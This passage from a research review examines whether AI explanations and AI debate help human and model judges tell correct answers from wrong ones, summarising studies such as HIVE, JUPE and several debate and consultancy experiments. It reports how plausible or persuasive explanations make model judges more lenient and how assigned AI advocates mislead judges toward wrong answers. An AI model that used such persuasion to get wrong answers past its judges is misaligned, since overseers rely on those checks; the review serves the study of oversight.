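The methods that query the model again did about equally well on correct and incorrect decisions, which Teofili and colleagues call a "qualitative advantage". The faithfulness of self-explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B also varied little with correctness. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's importance scores were less faithful when its decision was wrong, by 0.47 and 0.48 with two of the prompts but only 0.09 when the prompt included worked examples.

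The large gaps call for caution because the faithfulness score measures how quickly performance falls as the most important features are removed, and a set of wrong decisions has no performance to lose. The scores for correct and wrong decisions are comparable only if the researchers measured performance against each model's original answers. The test of proposed edits avoids this problem because it checks only whether an edit reverses the decision. On that measure, Claude's gaps were smaller and went in both directions, from 12 points in favor of wrong decisions to 13 points in favor of correct ones.

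Teofili and colleagues are right to count the lack of variation as a strength if the aim is to learn why the model gave one answer rather than another. An engineer who wants to know why a model merged two different cameras needs an explanation that is as accurate for this mistake as for a correct decision.

If a method's explanations are equally faithful for correct and incorrect answers, their faithfulness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't help a user decide whether to merge the records. Their content may still expose a mistake to someone who knows about cameras. A drop in quality on wrong decisions could serve as a warning. A user could check for it without knowing the right answer by applying the proposed edit and seeing whether the decision changes. But Claude's 13-point gap would be a weak warning. If 75% of the edits worked for correct decisions and 62% for wrong ones, a working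 edit would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

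## Whether people and model judges can tell the difference

A difference between two explanations is useful only to a reader who notices it and draws the right conclusion from it. For example, a computer can read the answer off BagNet's heat maps perfectly, but people often misread them. So a tester also has to test the readers, including the language models that developers now use to check other models' work.

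### People reading explanations of images

The BagNet result comes from HIVE, a set of 19 experiments in which Kim and colleagues tested 950 people, 50 in each. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The experiments also covered Grad-CAM and two classifiers that use examples as explanations. ProtoPNet matches parts of a photograph to prototypes, which are small patches of its training photographs. ProtoTree uses similar matches to choose a branch at each fork of a decision tree.

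The table covers both of HIVE's tasks. In one, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. In the other, they saw explanations for four unnamed classes and picked the correct class, so guessing would score 25%.

| Method and photographs | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Likelihood ratio | Correct class picked, model right | Correct class picked, model wrong |
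| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 | 54.5% | not tested |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 | 33.8% | not tested |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 | 38.4% | 26.0% |

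On average, participants believed 71% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. They picked the correct class about 40% of the time overall. The explanations helped least when the model was wrong. In those cases the average was 29%, and only the score for BagNet on birds is distinguishable from guessing.

Grad-CAM on birds has the best score in the table for picking the correct class when the model was right, but one of the worst likelihood ratios. Its maps mostly help people identify which of four classes the model ranked highest, which is also the correct class when the model is right. This doesn't help people judge whether a single prediction is correct, because that prediction is always the model's highest-ranked class.

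The prototype methods explain a prediction by the resemblance between one part of a photograph and another, so the explanation convinces only people who see that resemblance. Participants' similarity ratings barely correlated with ProtoTree's (0.06). The participants seemed to understand decision trees well enough, since they correctly answered 86.5% of the practice questions about one.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE tested these methods unfairly. The experiments sorted the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, although many such classifiers work by combining those scores across classes. The paper also considers fine-grained ratings of vague qualities unreliable. These objections to the prototype results are reasonable, though Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because participants in their pilot studies found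 the full versions overwhelming. The objections don't affect the heat-map results.

Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between participants' confidence in a prediction and three automatic measures of how well a Grad-CAM map covers the object in the photograph, so these measures could not replace asking people. Participants also valued the explanations far more than their performance justified. They would give up explanations only for a model that was, on average, 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

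Later researchers have reused the design. *Sum-of-Parts* showed people explanations for four classes on 100 photographs and asked which class the model had predicted. The error bars were too large to identify a best method, which the paper notes is consistent with HIVE. This was also the easier of the two questions, since people had to identify the model's answer rather than the correct one.

None of these participants were experts. A birdwatcher might notice that a heat map doesn't highlight the one feature that separates two species, and Kim and colleagues say that an ideal study would use such experts.

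### People reading explanations from language models

HIVE's first author later ran a comparable experiment on text. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictitious language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on right answers and also on wrong ones. (An earlier fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, with only 16 people per condition, had found the same.)

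People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. These contradictions arose naturally, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. A more capable model would presumably contradict itself less often, so people would have this warning less often even though the model's answers might still be wrong.

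A reader who checks only whether an answer follows from the stated reasoning can miss most errors. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. When the models had to explain their answers, the passage reduced the share of responses with correct reasoning from 58% to 46%. The share in which the answer followed from the reasoning fell only from 86% to 85%.

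### Model judges

Cai and colleagues tested 14 model judges on questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models see things that aren't there. Their benchmark, JUPE, released in October 2026, keeps the image, the question and the answer fixed and changes only the explanation. Its main set has 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. GPT-5.4 mini produced all of these answers and their explanations.

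The plausible explanations were of three types. The model wrote a chain of thought together with its answer, and a plain justification after it. It also wrote persuasive arguments using 41 techniques, from flattery to threats. The empty and mismatched explanations served as controls. The table gives averages over the 14 judges. (A negative change in c means more leniency.)

| Explanation shown | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Change in c | Change in d′ |
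| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% | | |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 71.4% | 88.3% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 54.5% | 74.9% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| From another question | 25.5% | 46.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Plausible explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 points. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, so it greatly understates this effect. Gemma 3 27B became more accurate overall while rejecting fewer wrong answers.

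The average change in d′ was small. For plain justifications, the 95% interval runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so they could have modestly improved or reduced the judges' d′, which was only about 0.5 without explanations. The shift in the criterion is much better established, since 12 of the 14 judges became more lenient.

Plausible explanations can mislead judges even when uncertainty is low. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, the same judge found it acceptable 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, but only 10% of the time with an empty one. Cai and colleagues also paired 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer these questions correctly themselves 93% of the time, but persuasive arguments still lowered the rate at which they rejected the wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

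Across the 41 techniques, there was zero correlation between how rhetorical the arguments were and how much they reduced rejection. Screening explanations for flattery or threats would therefore miss the problem, because an ordinary justification does as much harm.

The controls help to explain what the judges were reacting to. Empty explanations made them slightly stricter, so the mere presence of text can't account for the leniency. Lukassen and colleagues had suspected that it raised their own judges' confidence. Mismatched explanations, which were easy to spot, made all 14 judges much stricter. The leniency therefore seems to come from specific support for the answer. But an explanation taken from another question is no evidence of whether this answer is right, and the judges rejected 54% of right answers when they saw one, up from 23%. They seem to have judged the answer by the quality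 of the explanation.

Like text, pictures can make judges less likely to reject wrong answers. On a separate set of questions about everyday scenes, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, rejection fell to 50.3%. A box can be drawn around the wrong object as easily as the right one, so it adds no evidence that the answer is correct.

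### Two judges that did not become more lenient

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the exceptions. Gemini's criterion became slightly stricter with plausible explanations, by 0.12, but it shifted by almost the same amount with empty ones. Mismatched explanations also affected Gemini least. It seems to have given the content of explanations little weight and relied mostly on the image.

Luna's d′ rose by 0.50 with plain justifications, the largest gain of any judge. It also rose by 0.29 with empty ones, so good use of explanations may not account for the whole gain. Some of it may also be luck, since this is the best result among 14 judges and the standard error of a single judge's d′ is about 0.2 with 180 questions. On the everyday scenes, Luna too accepted slightly more wrong answers when they came with explanations.

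The open-source judges, which had between 2 and 32 billion parameters, were affected most. Their rejection of wrong answers fell by about 20 points, compared with 4 to 13 points for the four proprietary judges that became more lenient. The effect would probably be smaller in today's strongest models, none of which were tested. The researchers also set each judge's built-in reasoning to the lowest level available. The effect remained when they asked judges to reason before giving a verdict.

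### Warnings in the judge's instructions

Cai and colleagues tested several one-sentence additions to the instructions of 10 judges who were reading persuasive arguments. Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers raised the rejection of wrong answers the most, by 25% in relative terms, followed by telling it to work out its own answer first, at 13%. If the 10 judges started near the overall average of 30%, the gains were about 7 and 4 percentage points, which would reverse roughly half and a third of the drop the arguments had caused. Warning the judge that the explanation might be biased or persuasive helped less, as did having it summarize the explanation first.

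The conservative instruction doesn't seem to have made the judges reject answers indiscriminately, because on average they still accepted right answers 11% more often than they had without explanations. But its effect varied widely between models. It raised rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B and lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5 8B, so a developer would have to test it on the judge they plan to use.

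### Talking a model out of a correct answer

The judges in JUPE evaluated someone else's answer, but a false argument can also make a model get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5 27B on 300 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly seven times out of seven. Each prompt then included a note naming the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose. Some notes also gave a false argument for that option, which another model had written to be as persuasive as possible.

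Without a note, the model got about 1% of these questions wrong. A note with a false argument raised this to 67% when it came before the question and 40% when it came after the options. Notes without an argument did less harm, but they were more harmful when they came later. The model got 11% wrong when the note was in the system message (the instructions that precede the user's message) and 22% wrong when it came after the options. A tester should put explanations where the judge will see them in use, because moving the same paragraph can change the error rate by tens of percentage points.

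As in JUPE, the effect depended on the text's content. Adding unrelated sentences about gardening and soup to a bare note lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points.

A model that never changed its answer would reject valid arguments as well as false ones. Ni therefore gave both right and wrong advice on 100 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. In some versions, the model also received its own earlier reasoning and answer.

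| Advice | Earlier answer visible? | Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | Wrong answers corrected after right advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare note | No | 27.6% | 80.2% |
| Note with argument | No | 40.2% | 95.0% |
| Bare note | Yes | 1.9% | 23.3% |
| Note with argument | Yes | 20.5% | 71.4% |

The model followed right advice more often than wrong advice. When it could see its earlier answer, it followed both less often but was no better at telling them apart. If following right advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, d′ for bare notes was about 1.4 whether or not the earlier answer was visible. For notes with arguments, d′ fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when the earlier answer was visible.

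This result comes from one model, and models differ greatly in how easily they change their answers. Ni cites a 2026 comparison by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" reversed 45% of the same model's correct answers but less than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge that explanations hardly affected in JUPE.

Reasoning can spread a mistake even when it isn't written to mislead. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models each other's chains of thought on medical calculations, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. Sharing a chain of thought raised agreement between the models from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of that agreement was on the same wrong answer. GPT-OSS 20B was right 45% of the time with no reasoning and 24% of the time with reasoning from a much smaller model.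 Agreement among judges who have read the same explanation is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

Training can also make reasoning more influential without making it more reliable. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a small DeepSeek model's answers. Agreement among other models that read its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy did not improve (30% before, 29% after). With a second model, both agreement and accuracy rose. In a small survey, 15 researchers gave higher ratings to the kinds of reasoning that produced more agreement, so reasoning that persuades models may also appeal to people.

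### Showing the case for both answers

An obvious remedy is to also show readers the argument for the rival answer. If both arguments look equally good, readers can at least see that the explanation doesn't show which answer is right.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this on 192 people. Each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants first guessed alone, then discussed the question with a language model and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers asked it directly beforehand, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants also read a model-written argument for each option before the discussion.

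Overall, the participants were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. On the 192 questions where the model's original answer was wrong, they were right only 72 times, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had argued for the correct answer during the discussion, so the participant didn't have to catch an error.

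Reading both arguments made people move less toward the model's answer. People were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, with no detectable loss on the others. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. But the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a gain limited to those questions is only a quarter as large in overall accuracy. The benefit on those questions is plausible and fairly large, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis that found it.

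However, people who saw both arguments gave less accurate probabilities, probably because they became less confident in a model that was usually right. Showing both sides is therefore most useful where a wrong answer would do serious harm. As a compromise, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing reasons the AI might be wrong only when the user seems to trust it too much. The paper cites earlier studies in which such counter-explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers more than ordinary explanations did.

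A second argument helps only if the reader can find a difference between it and the first. HIVE's participants saw four explanations at once and still did little better than guessing when the model was wrong. Prior knowledge makes the difference easier to find. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues that had more optimistic results, and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

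### Explanations that readers can check

In 2023 Fok and Weld argued that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. For example, a model might say that 8,633 is not prime because it equals 89 × 97. Anyone with a calculator can check this, and no such factorization exists for a prime number. A paragraph about how numbers of this size are rarely prime would support the same answer just as well if the number were prime.

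Few questions have explanations that can be checked so completely, but a link to a source makes some checking possible. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, as they would if they were better at telling the two apart. Explanations increased reliance on right answers more than sources did, but they also increased reliance on wrong answers.

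*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) used two experiments to test citations that connect a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis behind them. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than without any explanation. In the other, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with computer code or no explanation.

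*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways to check a model's answer against a document. Some people had only the document, some also had passages a search tool retrieved from it, and some had an explanation by a language model. Both aids saved time, but the explanations made people worse at detecting wrong answers. The paper recommends retrieved passages for simple checks and suggests that the whole document may be better for complicated ones, where the passages could miss relevant facts.

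An explanation that draws on the evidence may do less harm than one that merely summarizes an argument. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged eight claims with the help of an AI prediction and two source documents. Some also saw an explanation of the prediction or of the model's uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to discuss the same experiment, reports that people followed wrong advice no more often with explanations built on extracts from the evidence than with no explanation. This is better than most results for explanations, but the experiment only failed to detect added harm and did not show a benefit. It also took place in a setting where everyone had the source documents.

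Layout can make checking easier as well. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to judge solutions to school math problems and find any faulty step. People who read an ordinary chain of thought scored 73.5%. Those who could step through the same reasoning with highlighted numbers scored 80.6%, and those who saw it as a diagram scored 85.6% and were slightly faster.

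These scores may reflect how well people find errors more than how well they tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers drew the solutions from a pool of 450 wrong and 50 right ones. If participants saw the same mixture, someone who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly without finding the faulty steps. Separate scores for right and wrong solutions would show whether the diagram helped people tell them apart or only made people more likely to call any solution wrong.

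Time and access to sources do not guarantee that people will catch wrong answers. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online, after reading GPT-4's answer. Those answers were right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Experts had judged that, for every wrong answer, at least one of these points was likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth. The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

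## Testing debate: does the side defending the wrong answer win as often?

Readers who see the case for both answers have to find the flaw in one of them on their own. In a debate, an opponent tries to find it for them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to argue for opposing answers before a human judge and rewarding whichever side the judge picks. A model can make a case for almost anything, but its opponent gains by exposing a false case.

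The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In their example, two models, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether this last point is right, rather than compare the two places in full.

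In a small first experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Neither agent could fake a pixel, though, and the paper warns that debate works only if debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal.

### What a single advocate tells the judge

In consultancy, unlike in debate, one model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Suppose the consultant is assigned the right answer half the time, and persuades the judge in 80% of those cases and in 70% of the cases where it defends the wrong answer. The judge is then right 80% of the time when the consultant defends the right answer and 30% of the time when it defends the wrong one, or 55% overall. The consultant succeeds 75% of the time, but it is only about 1.14 times as likely to succeed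 with the right answer as with the wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.70).

A better consultant can make the judge worse. If practice raises the two rates to 90% and 85%, the judge's accuracy falls to 52.5%.

Rates this close are realistic. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Arguing for the truth made the model more persuasive only with people who were already very confident in their own answer. Experience with the model helped only if people learned the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, they followed the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

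A judge can learn more from a consultant by ignoring how persuasive it sounds and relying only on checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a model that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks requirements at random and checks them against fixed records. If a quarter of the requirements are violated, ten random checks will all pass only about 6% of the time, whatever the model says. Most questions don't come with a list of requirements to sample from, and for those an opponent might help.

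### Running the test

If lying is harder than refuting, the side defending the wrong answer should win well under half of its debates. A tester can measure this as follows:

1. Pick a question with a known answer and a plausible wrong one. Before any argument, ask the judge for an answer and a level of confidence.
2. Assign the sides at random, then run the same debaters again with the sides exchanged.
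3. In each round, have both debaters write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds.
4. Show the transcript with each side first equally often.
5. Run consultancies on the same questions, once for each side, with the same total length.
6. Ask the judge again. Report how many judges who started wrong ended up right, and how many who started right ended up wrong.

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so without the exchange in step 2, a debater could win because it was given the easier side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made this exchange and also capped each transcript at 900 words, so a consultant's arguments could be twice as long as each debater's. Timing can also reveal which side a debater is on. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) held back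 each speech until both were ready, because the debater with the false side often took longer.

Simultaneous writing matters because the last speaker has an advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, compared it with a format in which the second debater could read the first one's speech before replying. In that format, they found a significant bias toward the second debater. Swapping the order of the speeches afterwards can't fix this, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers.

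Summaries omit the final step more often than any other. A five-point gain in accuracy could mean that debate corrected 5 judges in 100 and misled none, or that it corrected 25 and misled 20.

### Early experiments

In 2022 Parrish and colleagues tested debate with human debaters and judges, using questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset. The judges had only partial access to each story. Debates of one or two turns didn't make the judges significantly more accurate.

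The next two studies hid the story from the judge completely. The debaters could read it and quote from it, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. These quotations served the same purpose as the pixels in the 2018 experiment. Michael and colleagues recruited mostly student debaters and also tried GPT-4. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and both people and models as judges.

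| Debaters | Judges | Wrong side won the debate | Judge was wrong after consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 16% | 26% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 12% | 22% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 24% | 46% |

The wrong side lost most of the time in every case. Debate beat consultancy in three of the four rows, though the difference was only just significant for the student debaters (p = 0.04).

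The results for consultants show that, without an opponent, a more persuasive consultant can be less informative. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If they defended right and wrong answers equally often, they must have persuaded the judge of about 88% of the right answers, for a likelihood ratio of 2.2. GPT-4 persuaded judges of only 74% of the right answers but just 13% of the wrong ones, for a ratio of 5.7.

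Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they made models more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one a second model rated most convincing. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because the debaters improved more at arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. This is probably the best early evidence for the 2018 claim.

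But the judges in both studies couldn't read the story, so the debaters may have helped just by quoting it. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but by less, and it was little better than having the judge answer directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude from these results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better.

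### How much does the rebuttal add?

In debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge sees a case for each answer, and each side can attack the other's case. Only the second difference involves refuting lies.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much the first difference could explain. For the human consultants, hit and false-alarm rates of 88% and 40% give a d′ of about 1.43. A judge who read two independent cases of that quality side by side, with no rebuttal at all, should be right Φ(1.43/√2) = 84% of the time. Accuracy in the human debates was 84%. The same calculation for the human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues predicts about 86%, and they scored 88%. (It assumes that the two cases provide independent evidence and that judges had no prior knowledge, so the agreement is partly luck.)

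The first difference can matter even more for a model judge that accepts nearly every answer. A judge that accepts 98% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones scores 54% in consultancy, but should score about 71% when it compares the two answers side by side.

An experiment in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It tested "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each side but neither advocate sees the other's. Judge accuracy was about 77% in both double consultancy and debate. Either the debaters weren't meaningfully refuting each other, or the refutations didn't help the judge. Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals from their debates and found no measurable change.

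The wrong side loses most of these debates, but that alone isn't good evidence that it loses because of rebuttal. To attribute the losses to rebuttal, a tester needs double consultancy as a control.

### Judges who start with an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong views, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 skeptics. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

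Consultants persuaded many judges, despite the flat result for consultancy. When a judge initially disagreed, the consultant changed the judge's mind more than 75% of the time if it was defending the right answer and 51% of the time if it was defending the wrong one. Including judges who agreed from the start, judges ended up on the consultant's side in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 63% when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.3.

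For judges with mainstream views, the paper gives enough detail to separate the two directions of persuasion.

| | Wrong at first, right afterwards | Right at first, wrong afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 43% | 13% |
| Consultancy | 42% | 36% |

Debate did better than consultancy only because it misled fewer of the people who had been right. It didn't correct more mistakes. For skeptics, the two methods didn't differ significantly.

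Human judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after debates than after consultancies, though still not a good one. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

The largest study with nothing hidden is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). It collected 507 judgments, one per person, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each.

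| What participants saw | Right before | Right after | Right after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

After correction for multiple tests, only the gain in the second row of the table was significant (p = 0.028). That gain may somewhat overstate the debate's effect, because the group started well below 50%. If many of its first answers were guesses, guessing again would have brought it closer to 50% even without the debate.

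The percentages imply that 92 people were in that group, and 57.6% of 92 isn't distinguishable from chance. But two other groups also judged a debate on the same question before any discussion. Across all three groups, about 324 people, 59% were right. The wrong side therefore won about 41% of the time, with a rough 95% interval of 36% to 47%. So the correct side had an advantage with these judges, though a much smaller one than when debaters could quote from a hidden story. Whether debate beat consultancy is less certain, because the consultancy group had only about 80 people and the interval for the difference in final accuracy runs from about −2 to +22 points.

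Keeping only the confident judgments raised accuracy. People who judged a debate alone, or before discussing it with others, were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% of the judgments met that threshold.

When Carro and colleagues combined people's judgments in a vote weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This result comes from the same people already counted in the table, so it isn't independent confirmation. Letting people talk after the debate added nothing.

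### Model judges

In the same study, several language models together made more than 75,000 judgments of the debates. The table shows results for judges that the researchers had not assigned an opinion.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
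| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were significant. Most of these models already answered correctly, which left little room for improvement. Gemma's loss is harder to explain this way, since its accuracy as a judge fell from almost three quarters to chance. The models tested are also weaker than today's best.

To create mistaken judges, the researchers told models to hold a general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while with a true belief it went from 91% to 93%. It seems to have interpreted each debate as support for the belief it was assigned. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% with a false belief. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the reasons were strong enough, so the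 researchers acknowledge that some of the failure to correct false beliefs may reflect instruction-following rather than resistance to the arguments.

The researchers also had panels of three or seven model judges discuss each debate afterwards, to see what a judge would do if it disagreed with the majority.

| Panel | Dropped a correct minority answer | Dropped an incorrect minority answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
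| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

When all the judges on a panel were the same model, they gave up correct answers more readily than incorrect ones, even though the judges with correct answers were, if anything, more confident. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the claim about lying and refuting. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The asymmetry wasn't significant in the researchers' statistical model of three-judge panels, which accounted for confidence (p = 0.22), and the false beliefs may simply have been more entrenched. In mixed panels the asymmetry was reversed, but the reversal was significant only with seven judges. Discussion raised accuracy only in mixed panels of seven,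 from 58% to 64%.

### When the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate will help a model acting as judge. In their version, a proposer solves a problem and defends the solution, and a critic may agree or disagree. Neither has to defend an answer it considers wrong, which makes consultancy a fairer baseline. The problems were programming tasks and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and the judge could see everything.

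They scored judges with macro-F1, the average of a judge's scores for identifying correct solutions and for identifying incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything does badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
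| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Being better at solving the problems wasn't enough, since the debater was better at that in all five pairs. In the last two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at recognizing correct solutions. Those judges also stopped checking the solution themselves once a critic had spoken, and instead summarized the criticism as testimony.

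In the three pairs that benefited, the judge endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected roughly as many correct ones as before. The judge therefore got better at telling wrong solutions from correct ones, rather than becoming more suspicious of all of them. Good critics gave the judge something it could verify, such as an input on which the program failed.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers say, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. The condition is still worth checking before relying on debate. But checking it requires problems with known answers, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. A developer would have to measure the critic's advantage on checkable problems and hope that it carries over.

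The debaters' own beliefs may matter too. If both debaters think the wrong answer is right, the one defending it isn't lying, and the 2018 claim gives no reason to expect it to lose. In their 2025 study, Carro and colleagues tested this with moral and other disputed questions. They first established what each of four models believed, keeping 145 questions on which the answers were stable, and then had the models debate both sides. The models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model, it rated the one against the model's belief higher, especially for clarity and relevance.

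The first result suggests that debaters do worse when they argue for an answer they don't believe, but also that debate will be least reliable where the debaters themselves are mistaken. The second is a reason not to replace the debate with a rating of argument quality, since the better-written argument may be the one its author doesn't believe.

### Flaws that neither side can find

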